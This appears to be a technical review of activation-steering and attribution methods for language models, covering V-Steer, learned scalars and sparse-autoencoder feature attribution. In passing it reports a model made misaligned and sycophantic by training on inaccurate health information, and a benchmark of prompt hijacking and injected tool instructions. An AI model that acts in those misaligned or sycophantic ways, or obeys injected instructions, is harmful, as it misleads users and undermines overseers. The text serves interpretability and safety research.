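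V-Steer uses the scores only to choose which heads to edit. In every selected head, it multiplies the system instruction's contribution by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25, whether the head barely passes the margin or has the largest imbalance. If only direct effects are counted, this can raise the logit of a token it is meant to suppress. Suppose the system message asks for English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to begin with "Je". In one head, the user's instruction adds 1 logit to "Je" and the system's adds 0.5. With a small margin, the rule selects this head. The edit changes the two contributions to 0.25 and 1.75, so the head now adds 2 logits to "Je" instead of 1.5. In another head, the contributions are 1 and −0.5, and the same edit changes the total from 0.5 to −1.5, as intended. V-Steer works well overall, so either heads of the first kind are rare or the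 amplified system instruction acts largely through later components, whose effects the direct scores leave out.

### Results on conflicting instructions

The main test was Control Illusion, a 2025 benchmark in which a program checks whether a response obeys the system message. In its "Pure" format, the system message contains only a constraint. In its "Task" format, both messages also repeat the task. With short constraints, V-Steer raised the share of responses that obeyed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B in the Pure format, and from 4.9% to 92.0% for Llama-3.1-70B in the Task format. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint." to the system message never raised the share above 32%. This may be because the extra sentence barely changed the pattern of heads that favoured the user's instruction, as measured by their DLA scores.

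Gains were smaller on IHEval, a broader benchmark that also includes conflicts with earlier conversation turns and with tool output. V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 11.4% to 38.3%, below the 46.5% of a method that trains the model to respect the hierarchy. Combining V-Steer with a prompt that explains the hierarchy raised the score to 47.6%. V-Steer alone had no success against instructions injected into tool output.

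A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B varied which heads received the edit and kept the two multipliers fixed. Each column of the table shows one choice of heads. The first four rows give the percentage of responses that obeyed the system message, where "rich" prompts embed the constraint in longer text. The last row gives how often the output degenerated into repetition.

| Setting | Selected by DLA | All heads | Random half | All except those selected by DLA | Selected by gradient |
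|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Pure | 83.5 | 83.9 | 58.6 | 5.4 | 83.8 |
| Simple, Task | 85.6 | 86.3 | 69.2 | 6.6 | 86.2 |
| Rich, Pure | 79.8 | 81.2 | 59.6 | 16.2 | 80.8 |
| Rich, Task | 79.2 | 80.6 | 58.8 | 10.8 | 78.9 |
| Repetitive output | 0.02% | 0.29% | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.02% |

The best evidence for the selection rule is that editing only the heads DLA did not select left the model following instructions about as poorly as it did without steering, so steering depends on the selected heads. But editing every head worked slightly better than editing the selected ones in all four settings. Selecting heads reduced the rate of repetitive output, though that rate was below 1% in every case. The last column is for heads selected by gradient attribution, which uses the gradient of the output to estimate an edit's total effect. It did about as well as DLA but required more computation.

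These results support using DLA to sort heads into two groups. They provide little evidence about the sizes of the scores, because no version of the experiment gave higher-scoring heads a stronger edit.

### How V-Steer's multipliers were chosen

The multipliers 3.5 and 0.25 came from a search on 30 made-up conflicts that appear in neither benchmark. In one, the system message requires an answer of at least ten words, and the user asks for a description of a circle in at most three. The same multipliers were then the default for Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They transferred much better than the memory-head multipliers, but V-Steer edits a different set of heads on each prompt, which may make the exact strength less important.

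*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes the method as robust to the choice of factors. The average IHEval score of Llama-3.1-8B supports this, since it stayed between about 37% and 45% over a wide range of settings, but scores on individual tasks changed a lot. The table below gives three settings from that sweep, which used 30 samples per task. "Hijacking" tests whether the model resists a user's attempt to override the system message.

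| Multiplier for $P$ | Multiplier for $Q$ | Classification | Hijacking | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 86.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 26.7 | 90.0 | 38.7 |

The strongest edit scores best against hijacking partly because high strengths can make the text incoherent, and an incoherent response fails to do what the hijacker wanted. A search that maximised this score alone would therefore choose a strength that damages the model.

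Stronger steering can also reduce general ability. The researchers tested this with a cruder version of V-Steer that treats the entire system message as $P$ and the entire user message as $Q$. At the default multipliers, it brought obedience in the simple Pure setting to 82.9% but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Raising the multiplier for $Q$ from 0.25 to 0.75 brought MMLU accuracy back up to 64.2% but lowered obedience to 60.6%. Which setting is better depends on what the model is for. This is perhaps the best argument for setting the strength separately, since a DLA score doesn't measure how much general knowledge a developer would give up for obedience.

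### Why a given strength works

Each of these studies used the multipliers that performed best among those tried, and none explains why those values worked best. Yu and colleagues found that reversing a head worked better than other settings, Ortu and colleagues found that 5 worked better than 2 or 10, and V-Steer's search selected 3.5 and 0.25.

Searching for the strength may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model. But the search has to be repeated when the model or task changes, and failures are hard to interpret, as with the memory head on CounterFact. With a theory that predicted the right strength for a component, researchers could tell whether a failure came from a badly chosen component or a badly chosen multiplier.

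Using one strength for all selected heads may also limit performance. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* proposes, as future work, freezing the model and training a separate scaling coefficient for each layer and each group of heads that share value vectors.

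## Learning the strength, and testing attribution scores as multipliers

Stoehr and colleagues train the multiplier instead of searching for a good one. They attach a number to every place in the model they might want to edit, use gradient descent to find values that change the answer, and only then look at which places received large values. Yu and colleagues had worked in the opposite order, locating the memory head before editing it. The argument for training first is that a component only counts as influential for a task if editing it changes how the model does the task. But Stoehr and colleagues accept that a successful edit doesn't prove the computation happens at that spot, since edits elsewhere might work equally well.

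Activation scaling multiplies the vector $h$ at each location $i$ by $1 + \beta a_i$. A location is a combination of layer, token position and site, where the site is the attention layer's output, the MLP layer's output or the residual stream after the layer. The model's weights stay fixed.

Only the product $\beta a_i$ affects the model. Multiplying every $a_i$ by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten gives the same edit, so the scale of the $a_i$ is arbitrary unless $\beta$ is fixed. The training objective fixes $\beta$ by requiring the edit to work at $\beta = 1$ and to work in reverse at $\beta = -1$.

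### The three-part objective

One of the prompts is "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". Stoehr and colleagues count "Berlin" as the correct answer and "Paris" as the wrong one. Write $\Delta(\beta)$ for the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one at strength $\beta$. The first term of the objective, effectiveness, is the average over prompts of

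$$-\max\left(0,\; m - \Delta(1)\right) - \max\left(0,\; m + \Delta(-1)\right),$$

where the margin $m$ is the lead that the favoured answer must have. The best possible value is zero. Suppose that $m = 0$, $\Delta(1) = 2$ and $\Delta(-1) = 0.5$. The first part is zero because the model prefers "Berlin" at $\beta = 1$, as it should. At $\beta = -1$ it should prefer "Paris" but still favours "Berlin" by half a logit, so the effectiveness is −0.5.

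Requiring both directions sets a minimum size for the edit. If the logit difference changed linearly with $\beta$, the changes at $\beta = -1$ and $\beta = 1$ would be equal and opposite. For a prompt with an unedited difference of 2, the edit would then have to move the difference by more than 2 logits.

Faithfulness, the second term, penalises changes to the rest of the output. With $p_\beta$ for the model's next-token probabilities at strength $\beta$, it is the average of

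$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{1} \,\|\, p_0) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{-1} \,\|\, p_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is meant to keep the probabilities of tokens other than the two answers unchanged, but it sums over the whole vocabulary, including the answers. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, an edit that swaps them and changes nothing else still has a divergence of about 0.44. The first two terms therefore conflict even for an ideal edit.

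The third term, minimality, is $-\sum_i |a_i|$. This L1 penalty pushes the less useful multipliers towards 1, which leaves those components unedited. Training maximises the sum of the three terms, with weights $\lambda_F$ on faithfulness and $\lambda_M$ on minimality. Stoehr and colleagues evaluate the minimality of a trained intervention by counting the parameters whose absolute value is at least 0.01.

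### Scalars against steering vectors

The baseline is the same method, except that it learns a vector $v_i$ at each location instead of a scalar, so the edit becomes $h + \beta v_i$. Stoehr and colleagues compared the two on two tasks built from templates: conflicts about capitals, like the prompt about Germany, and indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues had studied. Within a task, all prompts have the same number of tokens because each parameter belongs to a fixed position. The largest models in the paper are GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, and many of the experiments use GPT-2 Small.

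On GPT-2 Small, the researchers trained both methods with the values 0, 1, 10 and 100 for each of $\lambda_F$, $\lambda_M$ and $m$. They then found the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both of the measures being compared. Each method supplied about half of the frontier for effectiveness against faithfulness, while the scalars supplied about 85% of the frontier for effectiveness against minimality.

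The second figure somewhat overstates the scalars' advantage, because minimality counts parameters and a steering vector at a single location of GPT-2 Small has 768. In GPT-2 XL, editing one site in each of the 48 layers for a 19-token prompt takes 912 scalars or 1,459,200 vector entries. Steering vectors could therefore be concentrated at fewer locations and still score worse on minimality. The even split on the other frontier is better evidence for scaling, because the scalars did about as well as the vectors with far fewer parameters.

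The learned values were small in some cases. When Stoehr and colleagues scaled the residual stream of GPT-2 XL on the prompt "When Anne met with Tom, Anne gave the book to", the values ranged from about −0.1 to 0.1. The multipliers at $\beta = 1$ were therefore between roughly 0.9 and 1.1, but the preferred answer still flipped between $\beta = -1$ and $\beta = 1$. The values were positive at "Tom", the correct answer, around layers 15 to 20, and negative at "Anne".

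Such small multipliers can be enough partly because their effects compound. Multiplying the residual stream by 1.1 after each of five layers enlarges its initial contents by a factor of about 1.6. A single multiplication leaves the next layer's input unchanged, because layer normalisation divides the factor out, but it gives what the model has already added more weight relative to what it adds afterwards.

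Experiments with steering vectors gave some support to the idea that magnitude matters more than direction. Stoehr and colleagues trained the vectors five times on the same prompt and ranked the locations after each run. Rankings by change in norm (the vector's length) agreed almost perfectly between runs, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.979. Rankings by change in direction agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.350.

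Scalars did worse on whole sets of prompts. The next table gives each method's effectiveness on the capitals task in GPT-2 Small, where zero is a perfect score. All methods used the same training settings.

| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

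Dynamic scalars extend this approach to prompts of varying length. Each layer and site has one learned vector $g$, shared across all positions, and the scalar is computed from the activation $h$ as $a_i = g \cdot h / \lVert h \rVert$. The same $g$ can therefore strengthen one token's vector and weaken another's, regardless of their positions in the prompt.

The plain scalars have the worst score in every column, but much of the gap already appears on the training prompts. Their score worsened by 1.67 on the new template, compared with 2.10 for steering vectors. This looks more like underfitting than a failure to generalise, as one fixed number per location may be too little to flip a whole set of prompts. No method did well on the new template. Dynamic scalars also failed to transfer between tasks, as those trained on capitals had an effectiveness of −2.2 on indirect object identification.

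### Attribution scores in place of learned scalars

Any method that gives one score per location can supply the $a_i$. Stoehr and colleagues tested three kinds of attribution score on GPT-2 Small by inserting the scores unchanged into $1 + \beta a_i$ and varying $\beta$.

The first kind of score came from activation patching, where a location's score is the change in the logit difference after a patch there. The second came from attribution patching, a faster approximation that Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. It applies gradient attribution to the patching edit and estimates the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each patch. The third kind came from DLA.

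The prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", with "Warsaw" and "London" as the competing answers. The researchers scored the attention and MLP outputs at every layer and token position. All three kinds of score and the learned scalars highlighted overlapping locations at important tokens such as "London".

Stoehr and colleagues then varied $\beta$ and plotted the logits of the two answers. The activation-patching and attribution-patching scores steered the model successfully, which surprised them because neither method optimises for steering. Both also worked on a second prompt, where the answers were "Paris" and "Berlin". The DLA scores failed on both prompts.

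Stoehr and colleagues say the DLA scores are "on a much larger scale" but give no ratio. The colour scales of their heat maps allow a rough estimate.

| Source of the $a_i$ | Range of the colour scale | Multipliers at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scalars | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Activation patching | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Attribution patching | about −0.2 to 0 | about 0.8 to 1 |
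| DLA | −25 to 25 | −24 to 26 |

Judging by the ends of the colour scales, DLA scores were about 500 times as large as the learned scalars and 125 times as large as the activation-patching scores. These ratios are only good to an order of magnitude, because a colour scale doesn't necessarily end at the largest value. At $\beta = 1$, the DLA edit would multiply one layer's output by 26 and another's by −24. The logit plots suggest that this edit did heavy damage. The axes for the answers' logits are marked between 15 and 18 for the other scores, but at 0 and 10 for DLA.

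The plots run from about $\beta = -2.5$ to $\beta = 2.5$. For the largest DLA edit to be as mild as the largest learned edit at $\beta = 1$, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero on that axis. The experiment shows that DLA scores fail as multipliers when used unchanged with ordinary values of $\beta$. It does not show whether the same scores would steer the model if they were divided by a few hundred. For activation patching, Stoehr and colleagues propose keeping the scores fixed and learning $\beta$ afterwards. Doing the same for DLA would have shown whether the problem was the scale of the scores or the choice of locations.

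The failure may also be due to token positions. A DLA score at the first "London" relates to the prediction of the next token, here a full stop, rather than the answer at the end of the prompt. The experiment still used that score to set the scaling of the output at "London". Patching scores don't have this flaw, because a patch at any position can change the final answer through later components. The DLA edit may therefore have combined some relevant scores with many irrelevant ones.

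How the researchers normalised the DLA scores also matters, but the paper doesn't specify it. A score of 25 would exceed the logit of either answer in the unedited model. This could happen because large contributions cancel, or because the researchers projected the outputs onto the answer direction without dividing by $\sigma(r)$.

The evidence that the patching scores work comes from the same two prompts, with no success rate over a dataset. There is also no control with random scores of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the steering depended on choosing the right locations.

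### The same comparison at the last position

Two further comparisons in the paper avoid the problem with positions because they scale only attention head outputs at the last token. In the first, Stoehr and colleagues repeated a version of the memory-head analysis on Pythia-1.4B and trained activation scalars for the same heads. The DLA scores and the learned scalars overlapped considerably, and the memory head stood out in both. Some heads in lower layers also stood out in the learned scalars, which is less typical of DLA. This would be expected if those heads acted mainly through later components, since training takes such effects into account.

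The relative sizes were reversed, however, with a colour scale from −2.5 to 2.5 for DLA and from −5 to 5 for the learned scalars. Stoehr and colleagues describe editing the last position as highly effective overall, but they do not say separately how well the DLA scores worked.

The second comparison used GPT-2 Small and the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The researchers loosely reproduced the DLA-type head scores of Ortu and colleagues. Both methods identified head 10.7, one of the two heads that Ortu and colleagues had amplified. This time the scales were similar, with attribution scores ranging from −0.25 to 0.25 and learned scalars from about −0.4 to 0.

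DLA-type scores were hundreds of times larger than learned scalars in one experiment, half as large in another and about equal in the third. So the failure on the Poland prompt can't simply be due to DLA scores always being too large. At the last position, where the scores have their proper meaning, they were much closer in size to the learned scalars.

The learned scalars are also an inconsistent standard for comparison. Their range was 100 times wider in Pythia-1.4B than on the Poland prompt in GPT-2 Small. Stoehr and colleagues report that a larger margin, a weaker L1 penalty, noisier starting values or longer training produces scalars further from zero, although they argue that training gives the scalars "a well-defined scale" because the objective requires a flip between $\beta = -1$ and $\beta = 1$.

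Training length could have a large effect on the learned scalars. For a single prompt, they were typically trained for 25 epochs with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step if the gradient keeps its sign. If each epoch is one step, a scalar can move only about 0.025 from its starting point near zero. The range on the Poland prompt is of that order, so the optimiser's settings may have determined it as much as the objective did. The Pythia values of up to 5 must have come from quite different settings.

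### Learned gates in larger models

Stoehr and colleagues expected the amount of computation required to be the only obstacle to scaling up. No one seems to have published a replication of their DLA test on a larger model, but several later projects have trained similar multipliers.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) trains one gate per attention head in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a head but not amplify or reverse it. Training adjusts the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible.

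A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous because the head may be essential or may have no effect. Nam and colleagues therefore trained the gates twice, once with a slight pull towards 1 and once with a slight pull towards 0. The gates of heads that helped with the task stayed near 1 both times and those of harmful heads stayed near 0, while those of irrelevant heads moved towards 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Ablation confirmed the labels, as switching off helpful heads lowered the log-probability of the correct text, switching off harmful heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads changed it little.

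The labels of individual heads were much less stable. Nam and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds. On a set of syntax tasks, 68.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B counted as helpful in at least one run, but only 1.4% did in all ten. For mathematical reasoning, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. This makes a trained intervention hard to interpret, because a single run finds one sufficient set and does not reveal the others.

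Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, trained multipliers, or gates, to find heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B that contribute to confident errors on multiple-choice questions. They used the gate values only to rank the heads, then set the outputs of a few of them, typically six to eight, to zero. They report better-calibrated confidence with accuracy preserved.

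Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train scores for ranking alone. At every training step their method draws a random number $k$ and gives each component a weight

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k),$$

where $s_i$ is the component's score, the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. Each component then outputs a mixture of its normal output, with weight $\alpha_i$, and its output on a second prompt, with weight $1 - \alpha_i$. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer for large and small $k$ alike.

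On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes models up to Llama-3.1-8B, these scores identified important components significantly better than gradient attribution did. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, patches the rest and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains, averaged over different numbers of kept components. The intact model's logit difference counts as 1, so a score of 5.6 means the kept components favoured the right answer far more strongly than the whole model did. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the measure for having no upper limit. Their result is good evidence that training can find the right components, but the scores can't serve as multipliers as they stand, because adding 100 to every $s_i$ would lower $c_k$ by 100 and leave every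 weight unchanged.

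## Defining a score as the effect of a stated intervention

The remaining way to connect a score with a strength is to state the exact edit first, such as multiplying one head's output by 1.1, and then define the head's score as an estimate of how much that edit changes the model's output. Running the edit shows whether the estimate was right. Scores that only rank components, like those of Arora and colleagues, can't be checked this way.

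The standard estimate is gradient attribution. The gradient of the logit difference $Y$ with respect to a component's output $c_i$, written $\nabla_{c_i} Y$, is a vector. Each of its entries gives the rate at which $Y$ rises as the matching entry of $c_i$ rises. If an edit adds a vector $e$ to $c_i$, its estimated effect is

$$e \cdot \nabla_{c_i} Y .$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. These gradients include the effects that pass through later components, so the product estimates the total effect of the edit. This first-order estimate assumes that $Y$ keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the edit.

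A component's score depends on the edit, so the same component can score high for one edit and near zero for another. If a head's output is almost zero on some prompt, scaling it does almost nothing, but adding a steering vector at the same place could still have a large effect. A patch adds $c_i' - c_i$, and substituting that difference for $e$ gives attribution patching, whose scores Stoehr and colleagues used successfully as multipliers. The speed of attribution patching matters most in the largest models, which may have billions of places to patch (*AtP*, 2024).

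### The slope behind a DLA score

Scaling adds $\beta a_i c_i$, so its estimated effect is $\beta a_i \, (c_i \cdot \nabla_{c_i} Y)$. The part in brackets is a slope. If $m$ is the multiplier on component $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{dY}{dm}\right|_{m=1} = c_i \cdot \nabla_{c_i} Y .$$

The slope is measured in logits per unit of multiplier, so with a slope of 3, raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.1 should add about 0.3 logits.

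The DLA score $d_i$ is the slope of the logit difference with respect to $m$ in a simplified model where all later components keep their original outputs and the final normalisation is frozen. The logit difference then depends on component $i$ only through its own term in the DLA sum, and multiplying $c_i$ by $m$ changes that term from $d_i$ to $m d_i$. The slope is therefore $d_i$ at every $m$, so deleting the component lowers the logit difference by $d_i$ and doubling it raises the difference by $d_i$. In the real model, the slope at $m = 1$, the decrease from deletion and the increase from doubling can all differ.

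In the earlier toy model, head A has a DLA score of 6 and only the normalisation can react to an edit. With the scale recomputed for each multiplier, the logit difference and its slope are

$$Y(m) = \frac{12m - 4}{\sqrt{6m^2 - 4m + 2}}, \qquad \frac{dY}{dm} = \frac{16}{(6m^2 - 4m + 2)^{3/2}} .$$

At $m = 1$ the slope is 2, a third of the DLA score, because enlarging head A also enlarges the divisor. Deleting the head loses 6.8 logits, more than three times the loss estimated from this slope. So the DLA score is the better estimate for deleting this head, though the slope is more accurate for small adjustments to it.

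### What observed activations leave open

Many researchers choose which parts of a model to edit by finding those whose activity correlates with a behaviour, without computing any gradients. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether such correlations can predict an intervention's effect. They take gradient attribution, averaged over prompts, as the quantity that a score should estimate.

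Their study concerns the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of thousands. Each dictionary vector is the direction of one feature, and its coefficient in the sum is that feature's activation, which is zero on most tokens.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a feature-importance method that relies on observed activations, ranked one feature first for questions of this kind, but setting that feature to zero raised the probability only to 0.353. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although the edit vector was only a quarter as long. Gradient attribution predicted both changes fairly well. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their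 overall results, so it only illustrates the problem.

They also prove that the problem is a general one. Suppose a researcher has observed two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $F$ is the function that the rest of the model applies to them. Choose a direction $v$ at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$, and for any number $t$ define

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t \, v \cdot (x - x_1) .$$

The added term is zero at $x_1$, and also at $x_2$ because $v$ is orthogonal to $x_2 - x_1$. All the functions $F_t$ therefore fit the observations equally well, and any correlation or regression computed from the two prompts is the same for all of them. But their slopes along $v$ depend on $t$, so the effect of steering along $v$ could have any size and either sign.

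The same argument works for any number of prompts, as long as the average edit lies partly outside the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. This condition almost always held in the experiments. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, so the differences between their activations spanned at most ten dimensions, and more than 99.9% of the length of the median steering edit lay outside that span.

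Correlations may be more informative in practice than in this worst case, because the proof allows $F$ to be almost any smooth function and more prompts would widen the span. Anyone who has the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient. DLA also avoids it, at least for the direct path, because the answer direction comes from the weights.

### Probe coefficients and gradients in four models

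Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, adding numbers and identifying indirect objects. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure gradients and run interventions. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a regression over all prompts mostly picks up differences between answers. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task.

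The researchers compared the gradient with a linear probe, a regression of the output on how far the activation at the last position points in the feature's direction. The probe's coefficient is the implied change in output per unit of movement along that direction. The first two columns of numbers below give approximate medians. The first compares the coefficient with gradient attribution for features that FDFI selected, and the second compares it with the measured effect of a small steering step for the features with the largest coefficients. The last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the change in output when the researchers set a single feature to zero, excluding cases where the output didn't change.

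| Model | Coefficient ÷ attribution | Coefficient ÷ steering effect | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22 | 130 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 31 | 270 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 400 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 300 | 97% | 35% |

The oversized scores in this table are probe coefficients, not DLA scores. Guo and colleagues did not test DLA, so the ratios can't explain why DLA scores were hundreds of times larger than learned multipliers on the Poland prompt, and they are not a valid basis for rescaling DLA scores.

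Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap either. In a simulation where the true coefficient equalled the attribution and noise was the only source of error, the estimated coefficients exceeded the attributions by much smaller factors than those observed.

The probe's success rates of 17–35% look worse than guessing partly because of how Guo and colleagues counted. The probe used only the last position, where many features are never active. For those features it predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. Probes fitted on averages over all positions rarely had this problem, but their predicted signs still differed from the gradient's in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model, and they generally overstated the size of the effect.

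Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two predictions is the exact sum of three terms. The first comes from curvature, because a straight line through a few observed points can have a different slope from the function at those points. The second comes from correlation. If two quantities always rise together but the output depends on only one of them, a probe on the other will have a positive coefficient even though editing that quantity does not change the output. Each of these two terms was comparable in size to the coefficient.

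The third term matters for ablation, where the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it may vary together. In the paper's example, a feature is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and the output is $x^2/4$. The probe predicts that deleting the feature will change the output by −0.5 on average, and the gradient predicts −1. The actual average change is −0.5, as the probe predicts. The gradient's estimate is twice as large because the slope at $x = 2$ is twice the average slope between 0 and 2.

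### Small steps and large ones

The gradient predicted the effects of very small edits almost exactly. Guo and colleagues steered along each of 380 features by a quarter of its usual standard deviation. The attribution had the right sign for all 380, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. But these edits changed the probability of the answer by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%, which is too little to be useful for controlling a model.

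The researchers then steered by distances equal to a feature's largest activation on the evaluation prompts. For the features that FDFI selected, the attribution still had the right sign in about 95–98% of cases. Its error exceeded half the predicted effect in 4–24% of cases, depending on the model, and in 65–74% of cases at five times that distance. The first token of the answer changed in 5–22% of runs at the shorter distance and in 30–68% at the longer one. The approximation therefore got worse as the edits became strong enough to change answers.

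This test is also somewhat lenient because it measured the effect as half the difference between steering forwards and steering backwards, which cancels any curvature that is the same in both directions. A developer who steers in only one direction would get the full effect of that curvature.

### Choosing features by their attribution

Gradient attribution can still be useful for selecting features when its estimates of effect size are poor. Guo and colleagues checked which score ranked the most steerable feature first in 28 combinations of model and task where FDFI had selected at least two features. At a step of one standard deviation, attribution did so in all 28, FDFI in four and the probe coefficient in two. Random choice would be right in about three. At five times the largest activation, attribution was right in only five.

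In a second test, they chose sets of up to ten features on some prompts and deleted them on others. Sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in every combination tested. The advantage over FDFI was less certain, with attribution's sets having larger effects in 23 of 28 combinations. We should expect some advantage, since the procedure picks the set with the largest predicted effect. A large change in an answer's log-probability also isn't necessarily the change a developer wants.

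The OpenAI study *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) used a more practical measure to look for the features behind a model's bad behaviour. OpenAI had trained the model to give inaccurate health information, which also made it misaligned in other areas. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled 35 pairs of responses, each with one aligned and one misaligned response to the same prompt.

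Their stated edit was mean ablation along a feature's direction $d$. Let $a$ be the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts and $g$ the gradient of the loss on a response, which is higher when the response is less probable. The estimated rise in loss from the ablation is

$$-(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big) .$$

A feature scores high if removing it would make the response much less probable. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this score over the tokens of the prompt, subtracted the score for the aligned response from the score for the misaligned one, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences. For comparison, they also selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

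They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of the features chosen by attribution could push a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They found the same in a second case, using 148 pairs of responses, where a model sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

One feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, had the highest attribution in both cases. Steering with it also had the strongest effect of the features tested. It increased misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable validation by 40% in the other.

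This is good evidence that attribution can select features for steering, because new responses were graded independently of the gradient. It doesn't show that the size of a score predicts the size of a steering effect. The scores estimated the effect of removing a feature from the misaligned model, but the increases came from adding the feature to a separate, aligned model.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution, which finds features that did contribute to a response, from the plain gradient, which finds features that could. They consider the gradient more suitable for finding the best features to steer with. This follows from the definition of the edit. Adding $kv$ changes $Y$ to first order by $k\,(v \cdot \nabla Y)$, which doesn't depend on how active the feature already was.

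### When the slope changes along the way

A patch is often a large edit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution-patching estimates with real patches of the connections between components and found that they matched only weakly ($R^2$ = 0.27). Overall, the estimates were about twice the measured effects. For one connection with an unusually large estimate, the effect levelled off as the patch was gradually applied, so the initial slope overstated the effect of the full patch.

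*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error into $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{\mathsf T} H e$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Y$ with respect to the component's output, and a remainder that is usually smaller. Dividing the size of the first term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. If the score is near zero, the estimate is probably sound. A score near one means that the error may be as large as the estimate and that the estimate's sign could be wrong.

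In experiments, most of the error came from the way later layers respond, and the non-linearity at the patched component hardly predicted it. In Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting for curvature at each one cut the error by up to 82%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error on GPT-2, so running the real patch on a few components may be enough.

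Another remedy is to average the slope over the whole edit. In the toy model, the slope of 2 at $m = 1$ is a poor estimate of the 6.8 logits lost by deleting head A. The slopes at multipliers of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 are 8.0, 10.3, 6.4 and 2.9, and their average is 6.9. The single slope at the midpoint, $m = 0.5$, is 8.7, which is also much closer than 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also reports that gradients taken at the midpoint of a patch came closer to its real effect than gradients at the start.

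*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the averaging method to steering. The experiments add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma3-27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. To find the features through which the injection affects the answer, the paper multiplies the rate at which a feature's activation $A_f$ changes with the steering coefficient by the rate at which the output changes with $A_f$. A feature therefore scores near zero if the injection doesn't change its activation or if its activation doesn't affect the answer, even when the other effect is strong.

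Both slopes change as the coefficient increases, so the method integrates their product from zero to the full coefficient $k$ and divides by the total change in output, $\Delta Y$:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta Y} \int_0^{k} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_f} \, \frac{\partial A_f}{\partial \kappa} \, d\kappa .$$

The shares of all the features in a layer, plus the share from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, add up to one. Evaluating each point along the path takes about as much compute as four forward passes, regardless of the number of features.

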